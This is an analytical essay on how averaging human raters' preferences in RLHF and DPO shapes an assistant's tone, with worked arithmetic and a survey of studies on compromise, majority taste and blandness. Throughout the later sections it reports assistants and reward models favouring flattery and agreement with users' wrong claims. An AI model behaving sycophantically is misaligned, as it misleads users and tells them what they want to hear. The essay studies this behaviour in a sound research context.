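The third row looks like a failure only if average utility is the right standard, and there is a serious case for counting votes instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who developed the theory, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. For example, a small group that hated any expression of doubt could stop an assistant from hedging with any user.

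Intensity of preference is also hard to compare between people. In the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of a rater's preference is how consistently they choose. If two raters care equally but one is decisive and the other often hesitates or misreads, the first counts as caring a lot and the second as nearly indifferent. Averaging these strengths may favour decisive people over those with the most at stake.

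People could exaggerate their feelings too. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for ways to combine preferences so that nobody gains by misreporting their own. One solution is to ignore how strongly people feel and count only which option each person favours on each question. On this view, the procedure gives up information about intensity so that people can't manipulate it by overstating their case.

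However, the ordinary pooled score weights raters unequally. Someone who labels a thousand pairs has far more influence than someone who labels ten, and hesitant raters have less influence than decisive ones. Raters can also shift the score by exaggerating their preferences. In a crowd that is half Anas and half Carlas, if every Carla always clicked B, reply A's share would fall from 57 to 44 percent and the learned weight would become negative. With more than two replies, raters can also gain by voting against a strong rival of their favourite, a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

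The argument for averaging utilities is strongest when the majority has only a weak preference. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90 percent of users slightly prefer a reply that the other 10 percent find offensive. Each person in the majority gains 0.5 from that reply, and each person in the minority loses 10.5. The offensive reply wins 56 percent of the vote, although its average utility is −0.6. The paper favours the average partly for a technical reason. People's choices determine their utilities only up to an arbitrary constant, and a weighted sum is essentially the only way to combine utilities so that these constants don't affect how replies are ranked. But the paper calls the choice of method "inherently a social and policy question" and accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

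A utility of −4 means that a rater picks the plain reply 98 percent of the time. That figure could come from a settled but minor dislike of exclamation marks or from real distress at a machine pretending to be intimate. A headcount seems fair enough in the first case and rather callous in the second, but the raters' choices would look the same in both.

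## From the score to the reply: compromise, majority taste or indifference

An assistant trained on an averaged score may end up with a middling tone, adopt the majority's tone, or keep the tone it started with, depending on the raters and the replies they compared. The second stage of training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, and small differences in score can have large effects.

### The optimum of penalised training

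Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the assistant could give each reply any probability at all, the best choice would be

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of reply y, π(y) is the trained assistant's, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution π* and write out the divergence. For any assistant π, the training target then equals

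β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the assistant, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the target is highest when π equals π*. DPO relies on the same solution.

For two replies that differ only in warmth, with a learned weight w on the warmth, the formula reduces to

odds of a warm reply after training = odds before × exp(w/β)

Since w is the log-odds of the pooled vote, training raises those odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as a common default for DPO.

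The next table applies this to the learned weights of 0.31, 0.07 and 0 from the earlier examples, for a starting model that writes warm replies half the time.

| Vote for the warm reply | Learned weight | Warm replies, β = 1 | Warm replies, β = 0.1 | Warm replies, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.31 | 58% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 51.7% | 0.07 | 52% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

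At β = 0.1, a 58 percent vote produces a nearly uniform style. The second row is worse, because on average its raters lose more from warmth than they gain, and two thirds of the replies are warm. With an even vote, training doesn't change how often the assistant is warm. If it was warm 90 percent of the time before training, it still is, even though half the raters dislike warmth.

The starting habit also matters when the weight is not zero. With a weight of 0.31, an assistant that starts with 10 percent warm replies ends with 71 percent, and one that starts with 90 percent ends with 99.5 percent.

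Real replies differ in more than warmth, and this can change the result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's replies with the trait than among those without it. That average depends heavily on the few highest-scoring replies. Suppose warmth itself has a weight of 0 and every plain reply scores 0, but half the warm replies score +0.2 and half −0.2 because of their content. Warm and plain replies then have the same average score, but at β = 0.1 the share of warm replies rises from 50 to 79 percent because training favours the warm replies with higher-scoring content.

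Instead of running the second stage, some developers draw several replies and keep the one with the highest score. If the replies differ only in warmth and each has an even chance of being warm, the best of four will be warm 94 percent of the time, whether the weight on warmth is 0.31 or 0.001. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the optimum is always the single top-scoring reply, a result known as preference collapse.

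### How far to trust the arithmetic

These percentages describe an ideal optimum, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, whereas real training has limited data, model capacity and computing power. Their experiment supports the predicted direction of change. They took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer and sorted them by whether a reward model scored agreement above correction. As they chose the best reply from increasingly large sets, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others.

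Loss of variety also appears in trained models. Slocum and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for short stories about a doctor and a relative. The stories repeatedly used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship, although raters presumably had no strong feelings about either.

Their remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the assistant close to the starting model and one that directly rewards variety. With the right settings, if 58 percent of votes favour warmth, 58 percent of replies are warm. They found that a middle setting worked best in practice, because quality declined when they pushed variety too far. They also note that favouring the majority is useful when disagreement is only noise, since it works like taking a majority vote.

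Matching the vote is not clearly fairer when tastes really are opposed. In the crowd behind the 58 percent vote, 60 percent of people like warmth and 40 percent dislike it. If these people become the users, an assistant that is warm 96 percent of the time gives them the tone they prefer in 59 percent of replies. An assistant that is warm 58 percent of the time gives them their preferred tone in only 52 percent, because it chooses the tone without regard to who wants which.

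### Warmth in degrees

So far each reply has been either warm or plain. Suppose instead that warmth runs from 0 for a flat reply to 1 for an effusive one, and that half the raters like 0.25 best and the other half 0.75. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed this kind of ideal-point model, in which people prefer the option nearer to their own ideal. *PAL* (2024), which applies the idea to language models, adds that choices are less noisy when one option is much nearer than the other.

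The score ranks replies by their Borda count, so the count tells us which degree of warmth scores highest. The answer depends on how raters choose and on which replies they compare:

| How raters choose | Warmth of the replies compared | Borda count at 0.25 and 0.75 | Borda count at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily, with dislike growing as the square of distance | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
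| Always the nearer reply | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Always the nearer reply | Evenly spread from −1 to 2 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

For the noisy raters, a reply's utility is −4 times its squared distance from their ideal, so they pick their ideal over the halfway reply only 56 percent of the time. Moving a reply from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the cooler group's utility by 0.25 but raises the warmer group's by 0.75, because utility changes less near a rater's ideal. Raters choose more consistently when the gap in utility is larger, so their choices reflect this difference and the score peaks at 0.5, a true compromise between the groups. At β = 0.1, an assistant whose replies were evenly spread in warmth before training would end with roughly two thirds of them between 0.39 and 0.61.

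When raters always pick the reply nearer their ideal, their choices don't show how much nearer it is. A reply at 0.25 wins every comparison in the cooler group. In the warmer group it beats only the replies below 0.25, a quarter of the total, so its count, the average of its two win rates, is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The halfway reply beats half the alternatives in each group, so its count is 0.50. The score now peaks at each group's ideal and dips between them, and the assistant would switch at random between the two styles.

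Even a small majority can upset that balance and make its taste prevail almost completely. If 55 percent of raters belonged to the cooler group, the counts at the two ideals would be 0.66 and 0.59. At β = 0.1, this gap makes a reply at 0.25, the cooler group's ideal, at least twenty times as likely as one at 0.75, if the starting model wrote both equally often.

When the replies range from −1 (hostile) to 2 (gushing), the peaks in the score disappear. Moving a reply from one group's ideal towards the other's loses as many comparisons in the first group as it gains in the second. The score is lower for hostile and gushing replies but the same everywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, so within that range the trained model keeps the starting model's usual tone.

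### What decides between the three outcomes

Where the score peaks depends partly on how consistently raters choose. When replies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and raters' dislike grows with the square of a reply's distance from their ideal, the score peaks at the halfway point until raters pick their ideal over the halfway reply about seven times in eight. If raters are more consistent than that, the peak splits into two, which move towards the ideals as consistency increases.

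For noisy raters, how dislike grows with distance from their ideal tone also matters. If it grew in proportion to distance, every reply between the ideals would have the same average utility. If it levelled off, so that a moderately wrong tone was nearly as bad as a very wrong one, the ideals would have higher average utility than the midpoint.

Even then the score can favour the middle. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary gets the highest score. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion". The medium summary's lead is tiny, however, because it wins only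 50.3 percent of its comparisons. At β = 0.1, an assistant that began with equal shares of each length would write medium summaries 36 percent of the time, so most of its summaries would still be long or short.

If raters always choose the reply nearer their ideal, the range of replies in the data determines whether the midpoint beats the cooler ideal. As a reply moves from 0.25 to 0.5, it loses the cooler group's votes against replies between 0 and 0.25 and gains the warmer group's votes against replies between 1 and 1.25. Its other gains and losses cancel out. The midpoint therefore wins if the data contain more replies that are slightly too warm even for the warmer group than replies that are slightly too cool even for the cooler group.

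Even an evenly divided group of raters can produce a one-sided assistant, because the starting model's habits shape the comparisons and training on those comparisons reinforces the habits. Suppose the starting model tends to be warm, so that 30 percent of its replies lie between 0.75 and 1 and only 10 percent between 0 and 0.25. The count is then 0.65 at the warmer ideal and 0.55 at the cooler one. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the warmer style over the cooler by more than fifty, even though the two groups of raters are the same size.

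*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that adding near-copies of some replies to the data can change what standard reward learning produces. It proposes giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, tries to make the replies more varied.

All of this assumes that raters have an ideal somewhere in the middle. If some raters always want more warmth and others always want less, the score rises or falls steadily with warmth instead of peaking between the extremes. With a weight of 0.31 on each unit of warmth and β = 0.1, an assistant whose warmth was evenly spread from 0 to 1 would move from an average of 0.5 to 0.72. The weak slopes estimated for emotional content suggest noisy choices, which favour compromise if ideal points exist, but those estimates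 come from a random-slope model, which assumes there are no ideal points.

### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues give the best-known illustration of a bad compromise. In their simulation, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A randomly chosen rater compares two cups, and the dataset records the choice without the rater's name. The trained model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

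The two drinkers differ in more than their ideal temperatures. On a scale from −10 to 10, the iced drinker's ideal is −2.5 and the hot drinker's is 2.5. The hot drinker makes three fifths of the choices, but the iced drinker is much fussier, with a preference curve a quarter as wide (a standard deviation of 0.25 against 1.0). Each rater's dislike grows with squared distance from the ideal, as in the noisy case above, but both choose far more consistently here. Even the hot drinker picks a cup at 2.5 over one at 0 about 96 percent of the time.

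Consistent raters and a wide, even range of temperatures should make the score nearly flat between the ideals, with a tilt towards the larger group. The Borda counts implied by the published settings bear this out:

| Temperature | Borda count |
|---|---|
| −2.5 (iced drinker's ideal) | 0.69 |
| 0 (halfway) | 0.76 |
| 1.3 (highest count) | 0.78 |
| 2.5 (hot drinker's ideal) | 0.75 |

The hot drinker's extra choices pull the score's peak towards 2.5. It stops at about 1.3 because the hot drinker barely minds a slightly cooler cup, while the iced drinker keeps choosing the colder one. If both made the same number of choices, the peak would be at about 0.6. The model serves lukewarm coffee mainly because its score is nearly the same for all temperatures from iced to hot, and only to a small extent because the score is higher in the middle.

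The simulation also doesn't amplify the reward. It makes the probability of each temperature proportional to exp(r), which corresponds to β = 1 with a starting model that gives every temperature equal probability. At β = 0.1 the cups would cluster more tightly around the peak, which is on the warm side of lukewarm.

In a companion simulation, a single rater liked both iced and hot coffee but nothing in between, and the reward model recovered both peaks. Since the model could represent a preference with two peaks, the problem came from combining two people's choices as if one person had made them.

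### Medium-length sentences

The same team repeated the experiment with small language models trained on a collection of single sentences. One model learned from sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) and another from sentences of 30 to 50. These two served as synthetic raters, one favoring short sentences and the other long ones. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, generated 32,768 pairs of sentences for them to compare and then learned from their choices.

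The researchers had to correct the raters' choices for sentence length. A language model gives any particular long sentence a very low probability because it multiplies the probabilities of many tokens. Before the correction, the rater trained on long sentences chose short ones over long ones 97 percent of the time. The correction reduced that figure to 5 percent.

They then compared two ways of combining the tastes. When each choice came from one of the two raters, picked at random, the trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models trained on either rater alone. When all the choices came from one synthetic rater who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote both and avoided medium-length ones.

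This looks like a compromise, as in the lukewarm coffee example, but the raters' choices do not show a preference for medium sentences. If we average the published figures for the two raters, short sentences beat medium ones 60 percent of the time and long ones 53 percent, and medium sentences beat long ones 57 percent, so short sentences should have scored highest. The third model could already write medium sentences before it was trained on any choices, and the pooled choices pushed it only weakly toward another length. The result may owe as much to indifference as to compromise.

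Dumoulin and colleagues specified in the model that there were two groups, which let them separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice. The same approach failed on the sentences.

### Larger models and real raters

Later work has confirmed parts of this account, mostly with simulated raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* arranged 40 possible replies in a circle and simulated three equally common types of rater, whose ideal replies were at positions −10, 0 and 10. Replies near −10 and 10 had the highest average utility, but the model trained with DPO favoured those near 0.

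The paper's test with simulated tastes in text length also covered DPO. A Llama-3-8B model trained on the pooled choices ranked pairs of replies in line with the average preference 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one trained only on unanimous choices. The test measured how the models ranked existing replies, so it cannot show whether the replies they wrote became medium-length.

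In surveys of real people, a compromise answer sometimes has the highest Borda count. The paper examined a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" was only the second or third most popular answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, but it had the highest Borda count. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. In most of the questions, the two rankings agreed.

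One large model also appears to follow majority taste in some choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analysed choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. One pattern, which favoured protecting the vulnerable, accounted for 59 percent of people's comparisons, and another, which favoured people of high status, accounted for 26 percent. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched only the first pattern. But when it judged jokes, its choices were among the most varied of any rater's, so it did not follow a single taste in everything. The older, smaller Gemma 3 12B matched neither Moral Machine pattern. These comparisons cannot show how much preference training contributed to the results.

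Imai and colleagues come closer to the question by training on real raters' choices. They used DPO to train a Llama model on PRISM and Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable the model made the replies raters preferred than the ones they rejected. This margin tended to be smaller for education groups with fewer raters, as we would expect if larger groups dominate the pooled data. But the margins compare whole replies, and raters with the same education may have opposite tastes in tone.

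None of these experiments pooled the preferences of real people with opposite tastes in warmth and then measured how warm the trained assistant's replies became. To distinguish compromise, majority taste and indifference, researchers would also need to train assistants that start at different levels of warmth. Two such assistants would stay as far apart as they began if warmth didn't affect the score. If the score clearly peaked at one level of warmth, both would move toward that level, which would lie between the two groups' ideals under compromise or at the larger group's ideal under majority taste.

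## Does averaging make replies ingratiating and bland?

Two common complaints about chat assistants are that they flatter people and that they all sound alike. One explanation blames averaged preferences for both:

1. Raters disagree about many tone features, such as warmth and jokes.
2. Their likes and dislikes cancel out in the pooled score, which then neither rewards nor penalises those features.
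3. Praise, agreement and confidence please slightly more people than they annoy, so the score still rewards them.
4. Training turns this small reward into a strong habit.
5. Assistants become ingratiating and hard to tell apart.

The blog post *The Hivemind of Language Models* illustrates the charge of blandness with music. One listener likes classical and another likes experimental electronic, so the trained model recommends pop jazz to both: "Nobody hates it, nobody loves it." Pop jazz is a compromise between opposed tastes, whereas flattery raises a reply's score only if raters vote for it.

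### Cancelled features and the weight on praise

The evidence on warmth and apologies suggests that people have opposed but mostly mild tastes, and a taste that splits people evenly gets zero weight in the pooled score. However, the largest recent collection of votes shows no sign of big opposed camps. It comes from HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific, which sells human data to AI developers. People in the UK and the US talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then say which was better. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that by June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

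Prolific tried to predict each vote from measured features of the conversation, such as length, hedging and sycophancy. Accuracy levelled off at about 66 percent. Modelling hidden groups of raters with different preferences did not improve it, and showing a language model the rater's own past reasoning changed it by about one point. The groups should have helped if half of the raters strongly liked a measured feature and half strongly disliked it, but the average rater cast only about two votes, too few to place most people in a group. Prolific acknowledges that the unexplained votes could reflect real tastes or noise, and that the only way to tell is to ask the same people again.

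Even where the weights on contested features cancel, the cancellation doesn't automatically make praise more common. Suppose that warmth and praise occur independently in the starting model's replies and that their weights add up in the score. At the ideal optimum described in the previous section, training multiplies the odds of each feature by exp(w/β), where w is that feature's own weight. If praise has a weight of 0.1 and β is 0.1, the share of replies with praise rises from 50 to 73 percent, whether the weight on warmth is 0 or 2.

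The result changes when the features compete. Suppose a developer keeps the best of four replies, each with an even chance of being warm and an even chance of containing praise. If the weight on warmth is 2, the choice usually depends on warmth, and 74 percent of the replies kept contain praise. If the weight on warmth is 0, the choice depends only on praise, and the share rises to 94 percent. Opposing tastes that cancel out can therefore make an assistant more ingratiating under some training methods, but only if raters already favor praise overall.

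### Votes for praise, agreement and confidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that raters favour flattery. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

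Agreement can win because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement by having a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable reply |
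|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LM Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this advantage is deserved. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters in HH-RLHF and LM Arena preferred the more agreeable reply 14 to 15 points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23 points in LM Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment, where raters, if anything, slightly preferred a reply that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task makes a difference, because LM Arena visitors pick a personal favourite while Community Alignment asks people about values.

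HUMAINE also found a modest preference for flattery. It reports odds ratios, which show how much a reply's odds of winning are multiplied when it scores one standard deviation higher than its rival on a feature. A language model scored the features.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Win rate implied by the controlled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
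| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Confidence also helped, since the reply whose confidence better matched its grounds was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). This fits the *Feedback Forensics* finding that more confident replies won about 60% of the time.

Prolific stresses that people reward substance over surface appeal by 2.5 to 1. The ratio compares votes in which the more effective reply won without being longer or more flattering with votes in which a less effective reply that was longer or more flattering won. Prolific's other figures imply that these two kinds of win make up only about a quarter of all votes.

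Prolific also warns that a reward model trained on votes "pooled" without regard to which model wrote each reply would learn a bonus for sycophancy more than twice its real size. Both odds ratios combine all the raters, so the difference between them does not come from averaging people who disagree. HUMAINE supports the claim that flattery wins a few extra votes, but it does not show whether opposed tastes cancel out.

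Prolific's explanation for the difference, that some weak models happen to be sycophantic, is also puzzling. If losing models flattered more, flattery would look less popular in the pooled votes. A fall from 1.33 to 1.12 would normally mean that stronger models scored higher for sycophancy, which seems to conflict with Prolific's statement that the most flattering models rank near the bottom. The controlled figure could also be too low, because if a model wins votes by flattering everyone, the control counts those votes as the model's strength.

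None of these studies changed the tone while holding the content fixed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came closer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model produced two versions of each answer, one more sycophantic than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the more sycophantic version only about half the time.

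Added flattery therefore had no clear advantage. But the flattery was heavy-handed, and milder praise might have done better. One sample reply to a question about exercise opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The result is also ambiguous, like other even votes, and nobody judged more than three pairs.

Across these studies the advantage of praise and agreement ranges from nothing to about 59 percent of untied votes. Confidence has more consistent support.

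### From a small advantage to a strong habit

The controlled odds ratio of 1.12 corresponds to a weight of 0.11. By the earlier arithmetic, at β = 0.1 this weight would raise the share of replies with the feature from half to about three quarters.

Experiments on real assistants show a less regular pattern. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it.

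The researchers also tested the reward model with a request for truthful replies inserted before each conversation. With the request, the model consistently picked less sycophantic replies, so better replies were available that it did not pick without the request. But the assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published the model after each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a right answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinion, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The models went through instruction tuning, in which they learned to imitate written examples of good replies, before preference training. After instruction tuning, every model already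 had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from later training on automatically checked answers.

The small rises are partly what the theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues show that how much training changes a behaviour depends on p(1 − p), where p is how common the behaviour was before training. A reward that lifts agreement from 50 to 73 percent would lift it from 92 to only 97 percent. SmolLM3 already sided with the user in 92 percent of its replies on the opinion test before preference training, so agreement had little room to rise.

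Yang and colleagues' results also don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Language models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the instruction-tuning examples, so those examples may have passed on the older models' habits. In all three families, the chosen replies in the preference data also matched an internal signature of sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) report in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that language models of GPT-4's class labelled Tülu 3's preference data. Tülu 3's preference stage therefore provides little evidence about averaging human tastes.

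Averaging could still add praise if raters disagree about praise itself. Suppose that 55 percent of raters value it at +1 and 45 percent at −1. Replies with praise would win 52.3 percent of the pooled votes, which gives praise a weight of 0.09. At β = 0.1, training one assistant on everyone's votes would raise the share of its replies that contain praise from 50 to 72 percent. If each group had its own assistant, the majority's would nearly always praise and the minority's hardly ever would, so users overall would see praise in 55 percent of replies. Averaging adds the other 17 points because it gives the minority the majority's style.

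If instead every rater valued praise at +0.09, the pooled vote would be the same and the assistant would again praise in 72 percent of its replies. Separate assistants would also praise in 72 percent of theirs, so averaging would not have added any praise.

### Flattery without averaging

The simplest rival explanation is therefore that most raters like replies that agree with them. Raters can also make the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, showed crowd-workers a reply that corrected it and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. The crowd-workers could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

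More averaging would reduce some of these errors. If most people recognise the truth and the rest make mistakes independently, a majority of five raters is right more often than a single rater. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest combining the preferences of more people as one way to reduce sycophancy, which is the opposite of what one would recommend if averaging were the cause.

Reward models add errors of their own. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models in their audit then favored the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Three of the five came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates were 24, 31 and 43 percent. Averaging does not explain those differences, since the pipeline was the same for all three.

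The team also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in a reward model's internal activity that tracked agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions this way without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Their correction for the bias against hedging worked better. Before that correction, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

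Bharadwaj and colleagues tested an older set of reward models, which chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than human majorities did. Yet the models' choices differed from the human majority's on about 41 percent of the pairs, when coin tosses would have differed on 50 percent. The models chose sycophancy at about the right rate overall, but they were poor at predicting when people would prefer it.

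In the same test, language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85 percent of the time, much more often than people did. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges might therefore get a more ingratiating assistant even without averaging people's tastes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that written instructions for an AI judge can have a similar effect. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and, without mentioning sycophancy, asked Claude to write a rubric for each. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team then trained one small Llama model on Claude's rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value.

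For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, averaging 39.9 percent against 36.9 percent. The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Companies also choose how much their models flatter users. OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update, and Prolific reports that one developer's flagship model went from among the most sycophantic in HUMAINE to roughly neutral in one generation. Newer models in the study are no more sycophantic than older ones. A developer could hardly remove flattery so quickly, while people kept voting for it, if pooled votes made it inevitable.

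### Whether assistants have the same style

"Bland" can mean that assistants share a style, keep offering the same ideas, or give dull and noncommittal replies. These traits may have different causes.

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, compared the styles of nine models from different developers. They repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of 144, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told it to choose one and reply in that style without naming the trait. Another language model then read the reply and guessed which trait had been chosen. After 10,256 trials per model, the researchers ranked each model's traits from most to least preferred.

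The models' rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs of models. All nine favoured systematic, methodical and analytical styles. The rankings differed most on traits in the middle, such as playful and poetic, so the models kept some distinct personality.

Every model ranked "sycophantic" among its 15 least preferred traits, and "remorseful" also ranked low. This is some evidence against the idea that one process makes assistants both uniform and ingratiating. But the test is limited because "sycophantic" is an insult, and a model that avoids choosing the word may still praise a user's mediocre poem.

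The differences between GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1 suggest a possible cause. "Poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "enthusiastic" dropped 47 places, while "structured" rose from 9th to 1st. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two models share a base model. If so, later training made the newer one more businesslike, but the study can't show whether raters' preferences or OpenAI's decisions caused the change. The researchers suggest that different companies' models are alike because of similar training text, overlapping pools of raters and similar safety constraints, and call the result "quite overdetermined".

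HUMAINE's votes suggest that people don't reward a dull style. After controlling for model strength, a more engaging reply had an odds ratio of 1.31, slightly higher than the 1.28 for substance. Reasoning models, whose strong answers came across as careful and clinical, finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. A reward model trained on these votes would probably push an assistant away from a clinical manner.

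### Repeated ideas and stock phrases

Models seem to start repeating the same ideas well before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) used 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of how similar language models' answers are. They drew 50 replies to each request from versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 saved at different stages of training. Replies from the same model already read like paraphrases of one another after instruction tuning, and preference training made them only slightly more similar.

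To test whether instruction tuning itself caused the sameness, the researchers tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The model still used certain images repeatedly for most of those topics. They then added one example that compared time to a sandwich. It had no effect, and 48 percent of the model's metaphors for time were about a river. The model began to use an odd comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of it. A single example made an image much more common if the model already used it often.

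Base models also converged on preferred answers when the researchers prompted them in certain ways. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training brings out and strengthens habits learned from the original text. But their experiments concern ideas, and a model could repeat the same metaphor in a warm or cold tone. Preference training can also reduce variety, as the repetitive doctor stories in Slocum and colleagues' experiment showed.

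Stock phrases may have a different origin. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than", which occurs seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and even more often in papers written by GPT models. Two of the researchers labelled uses without knowing where they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They rarely agreed on which ones were annoying, but each found at least one in about half of the 2026 papers.

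Raters in public preference datasets favour replies with the phrase, and open reward models score those replies higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that this explains the phrase's spread. In a single reply, saying what something is not can look careful and precise. A rater who compares two replies never sees how tiresome the habit becomes, as with repeated apologies. The same could happen with compliments and cheerful openings.

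This mechanism doesn't depend on people disagreeing. One rater who mildly liked a phrase would be enough to cause it, provided that the rater always judged single replies. Asking people to compare whole conversations, or ten replies from each assistant, would address the problem, but giving each rater a personal reward model would not.

Reward models might also favour wording typical of familiar language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 replies were of each of ten language models and compared the results with scores from their five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. An assistant trained on such scores could drift towards one model's style, although the finding does not show that human raters like familiar wording.

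Reward models can also encourage noncommittal replies that raters do not want. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models preferred a vague answer that touched on many points to a specific one in about 61 percent of pairs, far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. An assistant that learned to be vague from such scores would be reproducing the reward model's error rather than an average of people's tastes.

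### An experiment to isolate averaging

No experiment so far seems to have separated averaging from these other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human choices without training a model on them, and Yang and colleagues compared stages of training that used different data. Studies that combined opposed tastes mostly used simulated raters.

To measure the effect of averaging, a study has to compare pooling and separating the choices of the same people. Comparing a divided group with a united one would not work, because both can produce the same pooled vote.

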